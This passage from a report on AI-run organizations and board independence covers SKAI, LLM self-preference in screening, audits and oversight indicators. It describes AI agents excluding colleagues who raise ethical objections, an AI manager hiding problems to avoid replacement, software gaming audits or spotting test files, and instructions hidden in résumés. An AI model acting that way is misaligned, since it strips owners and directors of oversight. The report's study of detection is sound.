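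| Anthropic | The Trust for four seats, the founders' share for three | The company's board chose the first trustees, the company is consulted on new ones, and founders may be able to overrule the Trust with employees |

In each case management had some way to influence the people who choose directors. OpenAI's 2023 crisis is the only case in which a sitting chief executive is known to have tried to change who sat on the body that chose directors, and he failed while the dispute stayed inside the boardroom. At Novo Nordisk, there is no sign that the chief executive influenced the foundation before it replaced him. The evidence about Anthropic is almost entirely rules, which show what management could do but not what it has done.

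Altman's attempt to remove Toner would have been harder under Anthropic's rules. Dario Amodei can't vote on the trustees or on the directors they elect, so to remove a director they elected, he would have to persuade the trustees or gather enough votes from founders and employees to overrule them. At OpenAI, Altman needed to persuade only a few fellow directors.

The rules don't protect Anthropic's board against the kind of pressure that reversed Altman's dismissal in 2023, when OpenAI's employees, who had no vote, threatened to resign. If the four directors whom the Trust elected dismissed Amodei, the founders could leave, much of the staff could follow, and a competitor or a large investor could offer them all jobs. The company might then have to take him back, even if the trustees kept every seat. If thezvi is right about the filing, Anthropic's employees could also vote with the founders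 to overrule the Trust.

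## How an AI-run organization could shape its own board

A chief executive influences a board through ordinary work, such as suggesting candidates, supervising the papers that directors read, hiring advisers and proposing changes to the rules. AI systems already do some of this work for executives, and an organization could let them do nearly all of it. How much they could affect the choice of directors depends on whether they advise a human executive, sit on the board or run the organization.

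### Adviser, director or manager

Many executives now take advice from AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) cites a large international survey in which top executives' use of AI rose by more than 50% in 2025, and chief executives used it more often than their colleagues. When an executive takes advice from AI, any influence over the board still belongs to her, though AI may help her exercise it.

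AI systems with a place on a board are much rarer. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) lists several. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, gave a system called Vital a vote on its investments. International Holding Company, in Abu Dhabi, appointed an AI observer without a vote in 2024, and Lloyds Banking Group in Britain is running a pilot. Most countries require directors to be people, so nearly all of these systems have a title but only advise.

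No established company seems to have software doing most of its management yet. Ferreira and Li cite a survey in which only 54% of the most advanced users of AI agents were pursuing uses where the software decides and acts alone. Businesses mostly use these agents for specialized tasks, such as processing insurance claims.

There also seems to be no documented case of an AI-run organization influencing who sits on its board. Hardly any organizations have been run by AI, and an early case might not become public. A company could truthfully report that its nominating committee had recommended a new director even if software had drawn up the initial list of candidates.

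### SKAI's seat in Kazakhstan

The best-known AI director, SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), sits on the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund. The government, the fund's only shareholder, elects its directors, and the prime minister chairs the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as a "digital independent member" of the board with voting rights.

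The announcement doesn't name SKAI's developers, but the system's parts come from the Kazakh state and the fund. SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model that belongs to the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence, according to BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026). SKAI runs on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio. The developers gave it the board's documents going back to 2008.

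The Samruk-Kazyna fund reported SKAI's first board meeting on October 17, 2025, in *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). SKAI contributed purchasing figures, which appear in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The fund had bought 721 billion tenge of goods from domestic producers in nine months, 75% more than a year earlier. The notice also compares 7,227 contracts with 497 producers that year to 414 contracts with 516 producers the year before. It is unlikely that 516 producers shared 414 contracts, so SKAI or the press office probably got a number wrong.

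SKAI took part in six meetings in its first few months. The fund's digitalization director told reporters in January 2026 that the board considers three to seven items at each meeting, which implies between 18 and 42 votes. SKAI gives an opinion on each item, and by then it had voted for practically all of them, as had the other members.

A human director with the same record might have agreed with everything, won changes beforehand or kept quiet out of fear. SKAI has no fees or reputation to lose, but its developers trained it on 17 years of the board's own documents. If the board approved nearly everything in those years, SKAI may have learned to do the same.

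SKAI's vote probably has no legal effect. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* reports that an association of minority shareholders asked Kazakhstan's financial regulator about the appointment and published the reply. The regulator said that only a natural person can be a director of a joint-stock company, whoever owns it, and that the fund's governance code had no provisions on AI. The reply is not a court ruling, but nobody has had much reason to sue, since SKAI's vote is unlikely to have decided anything.

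The fund has kept SKAI on its board. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, which includes changes made as late as April 2026, lists SKAI as one of eight members. It also lists four independent directors, all of them human.

### Can an organization supply its own independent director?

SKAI has no salary, relatives or stake in a supplier, so nothing on a stock exchange's list of disqualifying ties would apply to it. The exchanges wrote those lists for people, whose loyalties come from money, work and family. For software, who can change its answers matters more.

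Someone who writes an AI director's instructions, selects its documents or decides when to update its model can change how it votes at the next meeting. A chief executive who wants to remove a human director has to wait for an election or win over the other directors, and people notice. Changing a few lines of an AI director's instructions would leave the board's membership the same on paper.

At Samruk-Kazyna, control of the AI board member, SKAI, seems to be divided. The government, as shareholder, elects the board and owns the language model, which is the most important component. But the fund supplied the documents, and one of its portfolio companies runs the hardware. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* also uses the name SKAI for assistants that management is introducing in seven areas, including finance, procurement and risk, and plans to merge into one. The report doesn't say whether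 the board member shares a system with these assistants. If they do share one, directors who ask SKAI about a management proposal may get management's own analysis back.

A change of chief executive affects an AI director differently from a human one. The fund has since appointed a new head (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). Human directors who joined under his predecessor don't owe him their seats, but if the fund's management maintains SKAI, he inherits control of it along with the fund's other computer systems.

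An AI director could be reasonably independent of management if the shareholders, or an auditor they chose, controlled its instructions, documents and updates, and kept a record of every change. Like other outside directors, it would still rely on management for information, but more heavily, because it couldn't visit a factory or call a former employee.

### Screening candidates

Chief executives have long influenced the list of candidates by suggesting people and briefing search firms. Software could make the first cut from a much larger pool. A search firm might consider 100 candidates for a seat, while an AI system could read 10,000 profiles and pass 20 to the nominating committee, which would know almost nothing about the other 9,980.

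A language model's preferences at this stage may have nothing to do with a candidate's merits. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether models favor résumés they wrote themselves. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common and had a model rewrite each opening summary based on the rest of the résumé. The same model then chose the stronger of the two summaries, which were shown in random order.

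After the researchers controlled for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models showed a bias of 67% to 82% towards their own summaries. The bias is how often a model picked its own summary minus how often it picked the human one, so a model with an 82% bias chose its own about 91% of the time. Some of this could reflect better writing that the controls missed. But the three models the researchers checked against human judges still picked their own summaries in cases where the judges preferred the human version.

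Xu and colleagues also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Five candidates with human-written résumé summaries and five with summaries written by the evaluating model competed for four interviews. Candidates with the model's summaries were 23–60% more likely to get an interview. At 60%, they would get about 2.5 of the four interviews instead of two.

Suppose an organization's AI model finds 20 board candidates for management and writes a page on each, while shareholders nominate five candidates with letters they wrote themselves. If the same model then ranks all 25, the shareholders' candidates start at a disadvantage because the model didn't write their letters. This is true even if nobody has told the model to prefer management's choices and it has no information about which candidates would be lenient.

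None of the résumés came from board candidates, and the models are now old. The models' bias against text from other models was much weaker and less consistent, and wasn't statistically significant when human judges set the standard of quality. If models wrote everyone's letters, most of the disadvantage might disappear.

Simple fixes also reduce the bias. Telling the models to ignore who wrote the text cut it from 82% to 61% in one case and from 79% to 30% in another. Taking a majority vote among a large model and two small ones brought it down to 23–30%. However, the small models can outvote the large one, so some of the reduction may come with worse judgment. An organization can test its software and change its instructions more easily than it can test or change a chief executive's taste in people.

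### Why nobody has to intend it

A bias in screening can change a board if it lasts long enough. Suppose the screening software treats the current directors as examples of what to look for, but marks down people who challenge management, perhaps because their former colleagues write less enthusiastic references. If the odds that a seat holds a challenger fall by a fifth each time the whole board turns over, a board that starts evenly split would be about 44% challengers after one turnover, 39% after two and 25% after five.

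If directors served for eight years, five turnovers would take 40 years, so the effect in any one organization would be slow. A human chief executive with the same preference could do more damage sooner, but he would leave after perhaps ten years, and his successor might like to be challenged. The software could stay in use under several chief executives who each saw it as a neutral tool.

Chief executives' preferences also differ, so some of them cancel out across 500 companies. If 500 companies used the same model, its bias would push all their boards in the same direction. No single company would notice anything unusual, because its new directors would look much like those at the other companies.

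A committee can interrupt the process by choosing its own examples of good directors or interviewing a few people the software rejected. The software could also weaken a chief executive's influence, because it can find qualified people whom nobody in the company has met.

### Writing the papers directors read

Management has always written most of what a board reads, and it can steer a decision by leaving things out. For decisions about board seats, that material includes a profile of each candidate, an assessment of the skills the board lacks, and the annual review of each director's performance.

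If AI systems wrote these papers, fewer people would be able to object. An AI-run organization might have no executives like those who gave OpenAI's board much of its evidence against Altman. However, AI systems that work through written messages can leave a fuller record than executives who settle things by phone.

Objections can disappear in a group of AI agents even when no one suppresses them. An agent is a copy of an AI model with a role and a task. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a group of agents with different roles. In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote business proposals. The researchers based these tasks on cases in which US agencies had punished companies, such as a bank that raised its profits through discriminatory lending.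 The other two tasks involved writing software.

With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the groups wrote proposals that did more for the client's business than single agents' proposals but scored lower on ethics. Single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a 1-to-7 scale of how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published principles for its models. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused the task more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but a gap of 2.27 points remained among proposals that attempted the task. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the groups' work less ethical.

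Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to find out why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, worked on their part and ignored concerns that weren't in their instructions. In the consultancy, some agents raised ethical objections by email. Other agents ignored the objections and left the agents who raised them off later emails, so the objections didn't reach the final proposal.

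The same thing could happen when agents look for directors. Suppose a board asks for candidates who will challenge management. One agent searches for names, a second scores them on industry experience, and a third writes the profiles. If only the first agent's instructions mention challenging management, the other two will score and describe candidates without considering it. The board would get a list of experienced candidates and no sign that the later steps had left out its requirement.

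None of the 12 tasks concerned boards. The gap between the single agent and the group also depends a lot on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly vanished in the consultancy and in one software task but persisted in the other software task. OpenAI's models mostly showed no gap, in one case because both the single agent and the group scored badly. The study shows that a well-behaved model can behave worse as part of an organization, but not that it usually does. The result is unflattering to Anthropic's models, though most of the researchers work there.

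### Supplying the assistant that checks the papers

Directors could use AI to check what management tells them. Bana and Julka suggest that an AI assistant could help directors analyze public data and industry benchmarks, or search years of board papers for inconsistencies. In a study they describe, AI led executives at Giesswein, an Austrian company, to consider options they might otherwise have missed, but only when people questioned its answers.

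Much of this benefit depends on who provides the assistant. It would be natural for an organization that already runs on AI to give its directors an account on the same system, which would be cheap and secure and have all the documents. This would raise a concern similar to the one Bebchuk and Fried raised about pay consultants hired by management.

The system might then miss its own mistakes. As an invented example, suppose 10% of board papers leave out something important. If an assistant from a different supplier catches 70% of these omissions, 3% of the papers will still mislead the directors. If the assistant uses the same model that wrote the papers, it may rate the same facts as unimportant and catch only 20%, so 8% of the papers will mislead them. Two systems that make different mistakes can therefore be better than one that is slightly more accurate.

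An assistant's maintainers may also be able to see what directors ask it. If a director asks the assistant how hard it would be to replace the management system, and the organization's AI can read the question, she has in effect told management that she is asking. A director who realizes this may stop asking, as directors in Warther's model keep their doubts to themselves.

### Changing the rules and persuading shareholders

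Human managers and boards have often protected themselves by rewriting rules, as AIM ImmunoTech did with its nomination bylaws. Drafting new rules takes lawyers and time, and AI makes it much cheaper. A system that reviews the bylaws every month could propose a longer notice period for nominations, shorter board papers and a requirement that directors have experience with AI, with a plausible reason for each. The experience requirement would exclude many people who might ask basic questions.

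Directors would still have to approve each change, and a court could strike it down. But a court that looks for an improper purpose, as a Delaware court did with AIM's bylaws, may struggle to find one in a rule that software proposed as routine maintenance. Practice can also change before the rules do, as it did when SKAI joined Samruk-Kazyna's board.

Finally, management writes the case for its slate, and it can leave out awkward facts, as Tesla's 2018 proxy statement left out Musk's call with Ehrenpreis. AI could draft the proxy statement and answer shareholders' questions individually, giving each investor the argument most likely to persuade him. Some investors, including JPMorgan's asset managers, also use AI to decide how to vote. If their software favors AI-written text as strongly as the models in Xu and colleagues' experiment did, a dissident will be at a disadvantage unless he also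 uses AI to write his letter.

### Why owners might choose friendlier boards

AI could also make boards more lenient even if executives have no say in choosing directors. Ferreira and Li's model, which they updated in August 2026, is the first formal analysis of how AI affects boards. It builds on Adams and Ferreira's theory of friendly boards, in which a chief executive confides more in lenient directors. The events run in this order:

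1. The owners choose the chief executive's bonus and how independent the board will be, meaning the chance that it will be willing to dismiss her.
2. She finds a possible deal and tries to judge it.
3. If she can't, she either asks the board, which gives good advice but learns that she was out of her depth, or privately asks an AI system, which gives worse advice.
4. A board that is willing to dismiss her does so if she asked for help, because a replacement would on average be abler.

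She asks the board only if its better advice is worth more to her than the added risk to her job. Ferreira and Li illustrate the model with numbers, restated here in dollars. Suppose losing her job would cost her $4.8 million, she earns a $4 million bonus if the deal works out, and the board's advice is right 60% of the time. Without AI, she would get the deal wrong on her own, so the board's help is worth 60% of $4 million, or $2.4 million. She will accept up to a 50% chance of dismissal for that help.

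If she has an AI system that is right 20% of the time, the board's advice is only 40 percentage points better than the system's. That improvement is worth $1.6 million to her, so she will accept at most a 33% chance of dismissal. The owners also cut her bonus to about $3.3 million, because a safer job is part of her reward. The smaller bonus makes the board's help less valuable, so the highest chance she will accept drops to 28%. To keep her talking to the board, the owners must choose one that is little more than half as likely to dismiss her as before.

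In the model, the chief executive still takes her problems to the board and never uses the AI system for the hard ones. The owners lose simply because she could use it. The company keeps weak chief executives longer, and she is no better off, because her lower pay offsets her greater job security. If AI also makes her better at her own work, the owners choose an even friendlier board, but the company gains overall.

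Giving directors AI helps only partly. Making them better advisers gives the chief executive more reason to consult them, but only if AI improves their advice more than it improves her alternatives. Software that lets directors discover her difficulties themselves makes no difference, because the owners have already arranged for her to report them.

This is a theory without data. It predicts that, all else equal, companies whose chief executives use AI more will have less independent boards, dismiss their chief executives less often and pay them less. It assumes that the board still gives better advice than the AI system. If that stopped being true, the chief executive would have no reason to consult the directors about hard problems.

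The model also assumes that nobody can automate the chief executive's job, so applying it to an AI-run organization takes some guesswork. In the model, the chief executive and the owners are in conflict because she wants to keep her job. An AI manager that loses nothing when the owners replace it would not have this conflict. It could take every hard problem to the board, and the owners could make the board as tough as they like. That would be an advantage of AI management, but a system trained to finish its tasks may avoid anything that could get it replaced before it finishes. It would then have the same reason as the chief executive to keep problems from the board.

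### Gradual disempowerment, and a reply

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers can quit, customers can go elsewhere, and officials can refuse to carry out an order. If AI systems do most of the work, this dependence weakens, and people are left mainly with formal powers such as votes and property rights, which they use with information and advice from AI. People could gradually lose control of their institutions without any AI system seeking power.

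In 2023, employees' threats to leave OpenAI reversed Altman's dismissal, which shows how much the informal powers can matter. An AI-run organization would have few employees to protest a foolish decision by the board or to warn directors about a foolish decision by management.

But the same episode supports the reply that owners and the law can replace an AI manager more easily than a person. Unlike Altman, an AI manager has no loyal colleagues to take with it. It also has no severance terms or shares to vote. Owners could run a replacement alongside the old system for a month and compare the two, which they can't do with a chief executive. The law also keeps people in charge. Bana and Julka stress that human directors can't delegate their duties to AI and remain responsible for relying on it, so they have a personal reason to check its work.

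An organization can come to depend on a particular system more than the reply suggests. After several years, the system may hold most of the knowledge of how the business works. Its replacement may come from the same supplier or have been trained on similar data, and so could have the same bias in choosing directors.

Owners also have to want a replacement. They could probably remove an AI manager quickly after bad results, as Novo Nordisk and its foundation did with a human chief executive. But if profits were good and the directors had just started asking fewer questions, the owners would have little reason to investigate.

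## Measuring an AI-run organization's influence on its board

An outsider who suspects that an AI-run organization is shaping its own board will rarely find a document that proves it. It is more practical to track several indicators that should change if management influences who sits on the board, and to compare each with its baseline in organizations run by people. Researchers already count some of these indicators for human chief executives. The versions below for AI-run organizations are this report's proposals, as are the selection test, the method for testing a board's screening software and the trial of a second briefing. Nobody seems to have tried them on a real board.

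### Who first proposed each director

The measure is the share of new independent directors over the last five years whose names first came from management. Management includes any AI system that management configures. A name that such a system put on the long list counts as management's, even if a committee member later recommended it.

The nominating committee and the search software's logs hold the data needed to measure an AI's influence on its board. The SEC's categories for who recommended a nominee don't mention software, so a company could credit the independent director who forwarded the software's list.

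The human baseline is about 20% of directors with a disclosed source, which Ferri and colleagues think is too low.

A much higher share in an AI-run organization could have an innocent explanation, since software reads more profiles than any person and will find most names first. Comparing management's share of the seats with its share of the names is therefore a better measure. If the AI system supplied 95 of 100 names and got four of five seats, its candidates did worse than the others. If it supplied 50 of the 100 and got all five seats, the result needs more explanation.

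The organization could game the count by having the system mention a name to a friendly director, who then proposes it. The defense is to date each name from its first appearance in any of the organization's records and to keep a copy of those records with someone outside the organization.

### Co-option when the manager never leaves

For a human chief executive, co-option is the share of directors who joined the board after she took office. In an AI-run organization, it would be the share who joined after AI took over management. Listed companies usually publish the dates their directors joined, but not the date AI took over, which may be hard to determine. A workable definition is the day AI systems began making most operating decisions without a person approving them first.

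Co-option in Coles and colleagues' data averaged 0.47, with a median of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.32, so a board at 0.79 is only one standard deviation above average. That level isn't a bad sign in itself, since Hasan and Miah found reports of both benefits and harms from co-option.

The human baseline also depends on chief executives leaving. Those in the sample had been in office for about eight years on average, and co-option drops back to around zero whenever a successor arrives. An AI manager has no term, so that reset may never happen. If a nine-member board replaces one director a year, its co-option will be 0.56 five years after the AI takes over and 1 after nine years, even if the shareholders found every new director themselves.

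The obvious way to correct for tenure is to compare the board with others whose executives have served the same number of years. Coles and colleagues did this for chief executives by removing the part of co-option that tenure predicts. The remainder had a standard deviation of 0.22, which implies that tenure accounts for about half of the variation in co-option.

It is less obvious how to count when the organization changes its AI model. If every new model counted as a new chief executive, an organization that updated once a year would never exceed 1/9 on a nine-member board. But an update could change who gets picked. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI résumé screening, found that the "fast" and "slow" models of the same provider rated candidates differently. Still, the instructions, the stored records and the people who maintain the system usually remain after an update. The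 count should therefore continue across model changes unless the owners or directors choose a replacement from another supplier without the old system's help. The organization could also report a figure counted from the latest model.

An organization could game the measure by declaring the takeover late. If AI has drafted the shortlists since 2027 but the official takeover date is 2030, directors who joined in between will look like directors AI management inherited.

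### Dissenters who leave

This indicator is the share of dissenting directors who leave before their term ends, divided by the share of other directors who do. The corporate secretary, who keeps the minutes, has the data. Companies in China must disclose which directors dissented, so the Chinese voting records discussed earlier provide the human baseline.

A high ratio doesn't prove that management pushed anyone out, because a director who dislikes where the organization is going may object and then leave by choice. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters later gained seats on other boards. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, another study of Chinese listed companies, found that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who appointed them had left, or in the 60 days before. If an AI manager stays indefinitely, directors may never see such a departure, so they could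 dissent less often even if nobody suffers for speaking up.

A bigger problem is that recorded dissent is rare. If 11% of dissenters left early and 7% of other directors did, detecting that difference reliably would take several hundred dissenters, by a standard calculation. This indicator is therefore useful only across many boards.

A measure that counts only dissenting votes and early departures is easy to game. A system that can predict which directors will object to a proposal can withdraw it before the vote, or wait for the dissenters' terms to end and leave them off the next slate. Also counting written objections and failures to renominate would catch some of this.

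### Where directors get their information

One way to measure the AI system's influence on what directors know is to calculate the share of board papers that contain at least one important fact from a source the AI system neither wrote nor selected. The corporate secretary could count these papers.

Nobody seems to have published a baseline for human-run companies, whose directors also rely heavily on management's papers. The best comparison is with the same organization's board papers from before the AI took over. If 14 of 40 papers a year used to contain outside material and now three do, the directors have lost outside information, whatever the figure is at other companies.

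A low share of board papers with outside sources can be innocent, since a routine paper, such as one on a lease renewal, doesn't need an outside source. It makes sense to count only papers on management's performance, its replacement and the choice of directors. Management could still raise the share by adding a token outside quotation to every paper, or by hiring a consultant whose facts all come from the AI system. A stricter rule would count only sources that the directors chose and that reported to them directly.

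The other indicator is the share of directors whose main AI assistant for board work runs on the same model as management's system. Products with different names can run on the same model, so the comparison has to be between models.

Surveys suggest that sharing a model will be common without anyone arranging it. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) found that 58% of 531 governance professionals used ChatGPT for board work, 53% Microsoft Copilot, 28% Gemini and 24% Claude. On a nine-member board that matched those figures, about five directors would use ChatGPT. Many respondents used more than one tool, so fewer would have the same *main* assistant. OnBoard sells board software and has an interest in making consumer tools look risky.

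Other surveys agree that use is widespread but not on how directors use AI:

- OnBoard reports that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in six months, and that 54% of those used it to summarize documents.
- Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* surveyed 104 directors of US public companies. It reports that 82% had used generative AI and about 30% had summarized board materials with it.
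- NHH's *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, found that 75% used AI in some form and 40% used it to read ahead and summarize.

The corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers who would have to supply the data often don't have them. In Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), which mostly surveyed people in these roles, 71% of respondents at public companies did not know whether their board used AI for meetings. Only 8% said their company expected directors to check AI output or its sources. So directors would have to report which AI tools they use themselves.

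An organization could make the figure look good by offering directors assistants from three suppliers but giving all the assistants the same selection of documents, so that the directors would all miss the same information.

### Whether the board still replaces management

The last indicator is the share of serious failures after which the board replaced the AI system or cut its authority within a year. The board has to define serious failure in writing beforehand, for example as missing the profit plan by a third or giving directors false information. Routine updates don't count as replacement. The data are in the board's minutes.

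Coles and colleagues found forced departures of chief executives in 2.5% of company-years. At that rate, a typical company has about a 78% chance of going ten years without one, so a long record without a dismissal is weak evidence that the chief executive influences the board. Such a record should be stronger evidence at an AI-run company, because replacing software costs less than replacing a chief executive. If the board has kept the same system through four serious failures, either the system is very hard to replace or the directors aren't trying to replace it.

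They may also have good reasons. A fall in the oil price could have caused the failure, or the supplier may have fixed the fault in a day. Management can game the indicator by replacing one minor component after each failure, or by writing a definition of failure that sets a very low standard for performance.

The board could find out earlier whether it is able to replace the AI system by running a yearly drill. For one week, a backup supplier would take over part of the organization's management, and the board would record what went wrong. The drill would not show whether the directors were willing to replace the system.

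### Why one high number proves little

Suppose that one in ten AI-run organizations shapes its board, and that high co-option appears in 60% of those and in 30% of the rest. An outsider who sees high co-option should raise her estimate that the organization shapes its board from 10% to only 18%, because most organizations with high co-option don't. Co-option in human-run organizations averages near one half, so high values will be common even among honest organizations.

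If four indicators each had those odds and all four pointed the same way, her estimate would rise to 64%. This assumes that the indicators go wrong for unrelated reasons in any one organization. Co-option and failures to replace management can become more common, and dissent rarer, simply because the same system has been in place for a long time. Three indicators that change together for that reason provide little more evidence than one.

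Indicators are more convincing together when they have different innocent explanations. A long time in office can explain high co-option, but not why management's candidates got far more than their share of the seats or why directors stopped receiving outside material in the year of the takeover.

### A test of who got picked

Suppose a board has four vacancies and 12 qualified finalists, five of whom have a record of challenging management, such as voting to dismiss a chief executive elsewhere. The organization fills the vacancies with four finalists, none of whom has such a record.

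If that record played no part in the choice, every group of four would be equally likely. Of the 495 ways to pick four people from 12, 35 draw all four from the seven who aren't challengers, so chance alone would produce this result about 7% of the time.

Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. A single board can't provide one here. Even the most extreme outcome, seating no challengers, would occur by chance on about seven of every 100 honest boards, and the test would falsely flag them.

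Pooling boards changes this. Every board in the table has 12 finalists, five of them challengers, and fills four seats. Each board seats exactly one challenger, which doesn't look odd for any single board.

| Boards | Challengers expected by chance | Challengers seated | Probability of seating that few or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1 | 42% |
| 5 | 8.3 | 5 | 6% |
| 10 | 16.7 | 10 | 0.9% |

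If the ten boards used the same screening software, the last row would be good evidence that something they share, perhaps the software, disfavors challengers. It wouldn't show which boards that factor had affected, and some may have chosen freely. Investigators also have to choose the set of boards before seeing the results, because pooling only boards that already look suspicious will always produce a small probability.

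There are also innocent explanations to rule out. If three of the five challengers withdrew because they had other offers, the organization was choosing four people from nine, two of them challengers, and would seat no challengers 28% of the time by chance. Challengers might also have less industry experience, in which case the fair comparison is between finalists with similar experience. Whoever decides which candidates are challengers shouldn't know who got the seats.

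The test is easy to game if it starts with the finalists. Software that removes most challengers earlier could send the committee a list with only one, and the committee would seat none two-thirds of the time by chance. Applying the same test to each stage addresses this, and the early stages are also more informative because they involve more candidates. If 400 of 1,000 qualified profiles belong to challengers, but the software passes on only two challengers among 20 profiles, a number that low would occur by chance in fewer than one in 200 searches. One organization's logs could therefore provide stronger evidence than its final choices.

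### Rerunning the screening

An auditor can test the screening software without waiting for seats to become vacant. They can take the candidate files from a past search, change one thing and run the software again.

Researchers who study hiring already test for bias with matched profiles. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 6,007 real US job postings and built four pairs of profiles for each, with the profiles in a pair identical except for the candidate's name. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses AI agents to write the variants, because building matched résumés by hand every time a model is retrained takes too long. Its method also corrects for the number of comparisons, since enough comparisons will produce some apparent bias by chance. An AI-run organization that updates its models often would need a test that is similarly quick to repeat.

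For a board, the two versions of a candidate's file should differ in her record of challenging management. In one, she might have led the committee that dismissed a chief executive, and in the other, the committee that moved the headquarters. If the software consistently rates the headquarters version higher, it is penalizing the quality that shareholders may want most. The two achievements should otherwise be equally impressive, which is hard to arrange, so experienced directors would need to check the pairs first.

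The main difficulty is that screening software changes its decisions for trivial reasons. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's résumé in five ways without changing the facts. One version was wordier, for example, and another had the layout errors that come from converting a document. They scored each résumé separately and compared candidates in pairs. In the main results, rewording changed between 28.5% and 41.4% of the comparisons for six of the seven language models, and 45.6% for the seventh. These figures include changes from a tie to a narrow preference, and the models were small, so stronger systems may be steadier. Still, an auditor who changes a file and sees 30% of the decisions change can't conclude from that alone that the software is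 biased.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found another source of noise in four larger models. They used 210 résumés for 14 jobs, adding or removing qualifications so that they knew which candidate was stronger. When the models compared two résumés, they chose the stronger one significantly more often if it came second. Two of the models chose it less than half the time when it came first.

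Noise changes decisions in both directions, whereas bias mostly changes them in one. That suggests a design with three runs of, say, 200 files:

1. Run the original files.
2. Run them again with neutral rewording. Suppose 15 candidates join the shortlist and 15 drop off, which is the noise.
3. Run them with the record of challenging management replaced. Suppose 40 candidates join the shortlist and ten drop off.

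If each change were only noise, it would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. At least 40 of the 50 changes would then go in one direction less than once in 10,000 attempts, so noise is an unlikely explanation even if 50 changes don't look dramatic beside 30. The auditor should also shuffle the order of the files in every run.

Blinding works the same way. The auditor removes any mention of who recommended each candidate and has one writer redo all the files in the same style, because models can favor text they wrote themselves. If management's candidates then lose their lead, the software was responding to who recommended them or how their files were written.

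Software that is fair on average can still treat individuals inconsistently. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall effect of Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes, but one model scored the same weakened résumé for an IT job at 55 with one surname and 78 with another. Such differences may cancel out over thousands of applicants. But a board fills perhaps one seat a year, so a single difference could decide who gets it.

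Roy and colleagues also tested whether unauthorized users could get the screener to waive a requirement, shortlist a candidate regardless or reject a qualified one. With only a hiring rule in place, these requests succeeded about 65% of the time. Explicit permission rules and clear marking of users' requests cut this to as little as 1%. Instructions hidden in résumés worked about 96% of the time without protection and under 6% with it. An auditor could try the same requests on a board's screening software. The controls won't help if management is authorized to make exceptions, so the nominating committee would have to hold that permission.

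Reading the software's explanations isn't enough, because in the same study the models' stated reasons often didn't match their decisions. A human committee at the end of the process doesn't reliably remove a bias either. In an earlier experiment that Roy and colleagues cite, biased AI recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them.

None of these audits concerned board seats, and none varied whether a candidate had challenged management. They also tested setups the researchers had built. An organization could give the auditor a clean copy of its model without the instructions used in real searches, or its software might recognize the test files and evaluate them more carefully. Auditors would need access to the system the organization uses and would have to mix their altered files in with real ones.

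### A second briefing from someone else

Board papers are harder to audit than candidate files because nobody has a list of what they omit. An experiment can test for omissions indirectly by checking whether directors change their minds when they hear from someone else.

For each decision in the trial, directors would read management's paper and record a private opinion. Half of them, picked at random, would then get a briefing from an independent source, such as an auditor who has talked to customers and suppliers. The other half would get a second paper of the same length from management's own system. Everyone would then record an opinion again. Before the vote, all the directors would see all the material, so nobody would vote with less information than a colleague.

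Eight directors judging ten decisions would give 80 opinions, 40 in each group. Suppose directors turn against management's proposal in 12 of the 40 cases where they read the independent briefing, and in three of the other 40. The second group is needed because some people change their minds just from reading more. A gap that large would be hard to attribute to chance, though eight people answering ten times provide less information than 80 people answering once.

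The gap alone would not show which source is right. An independent author who expects to find fault may exaggerate, and the trial would then raise a false alarm about good papers. Comparing both briefings with how the decisions turned out would help, but that takes time. Management's system might also write fuller papers for the trial decisions if it could identify them in advance, so the board should pick those decisions at random after the papers are finished.

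There seems to be no published trial of this kind, but directors already do something similar without controls. In Corporate Board Member's survey, about 45% had used generative AI to prepare for discussions or to compare their company with its peers. If directors give the tool only management's papers, it offers another interpretation of the same facts.

### What organizations would have to disclose

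Outsiders can calculate very little of this now.

| Measure | What is public now | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Who first proposed each director | In the US, the type of recommender, once, for new nominees | A yearly table for every director, with software as a category and the name of whoever configured it |
| Co-option | Directors' joining dates | The date AI took over, and each change of model or supplier |
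| Dissenters' departures | Votes in China, and resignations over a disagreement in the US | Each director's votes and written objections |
| Outside sources in board papers | Nothing | A yearly count that an outside auditor has checked |
| Directors on management's model | Surveys only | A total for the board, without names |
| Replacing management after failure | Departures of chief executives | The definition of failure, set in advance, and what the board did each time |
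| Selection test | The nominees | The number of candidates and challengers at each stage |

Ferri and colleagues proposed the yearly table, except for the software category. They note that a company now discloses a director's source only in a paragraph of the first proxy statement after the director joins, so finding the sources for a whole board means reading years of filings.

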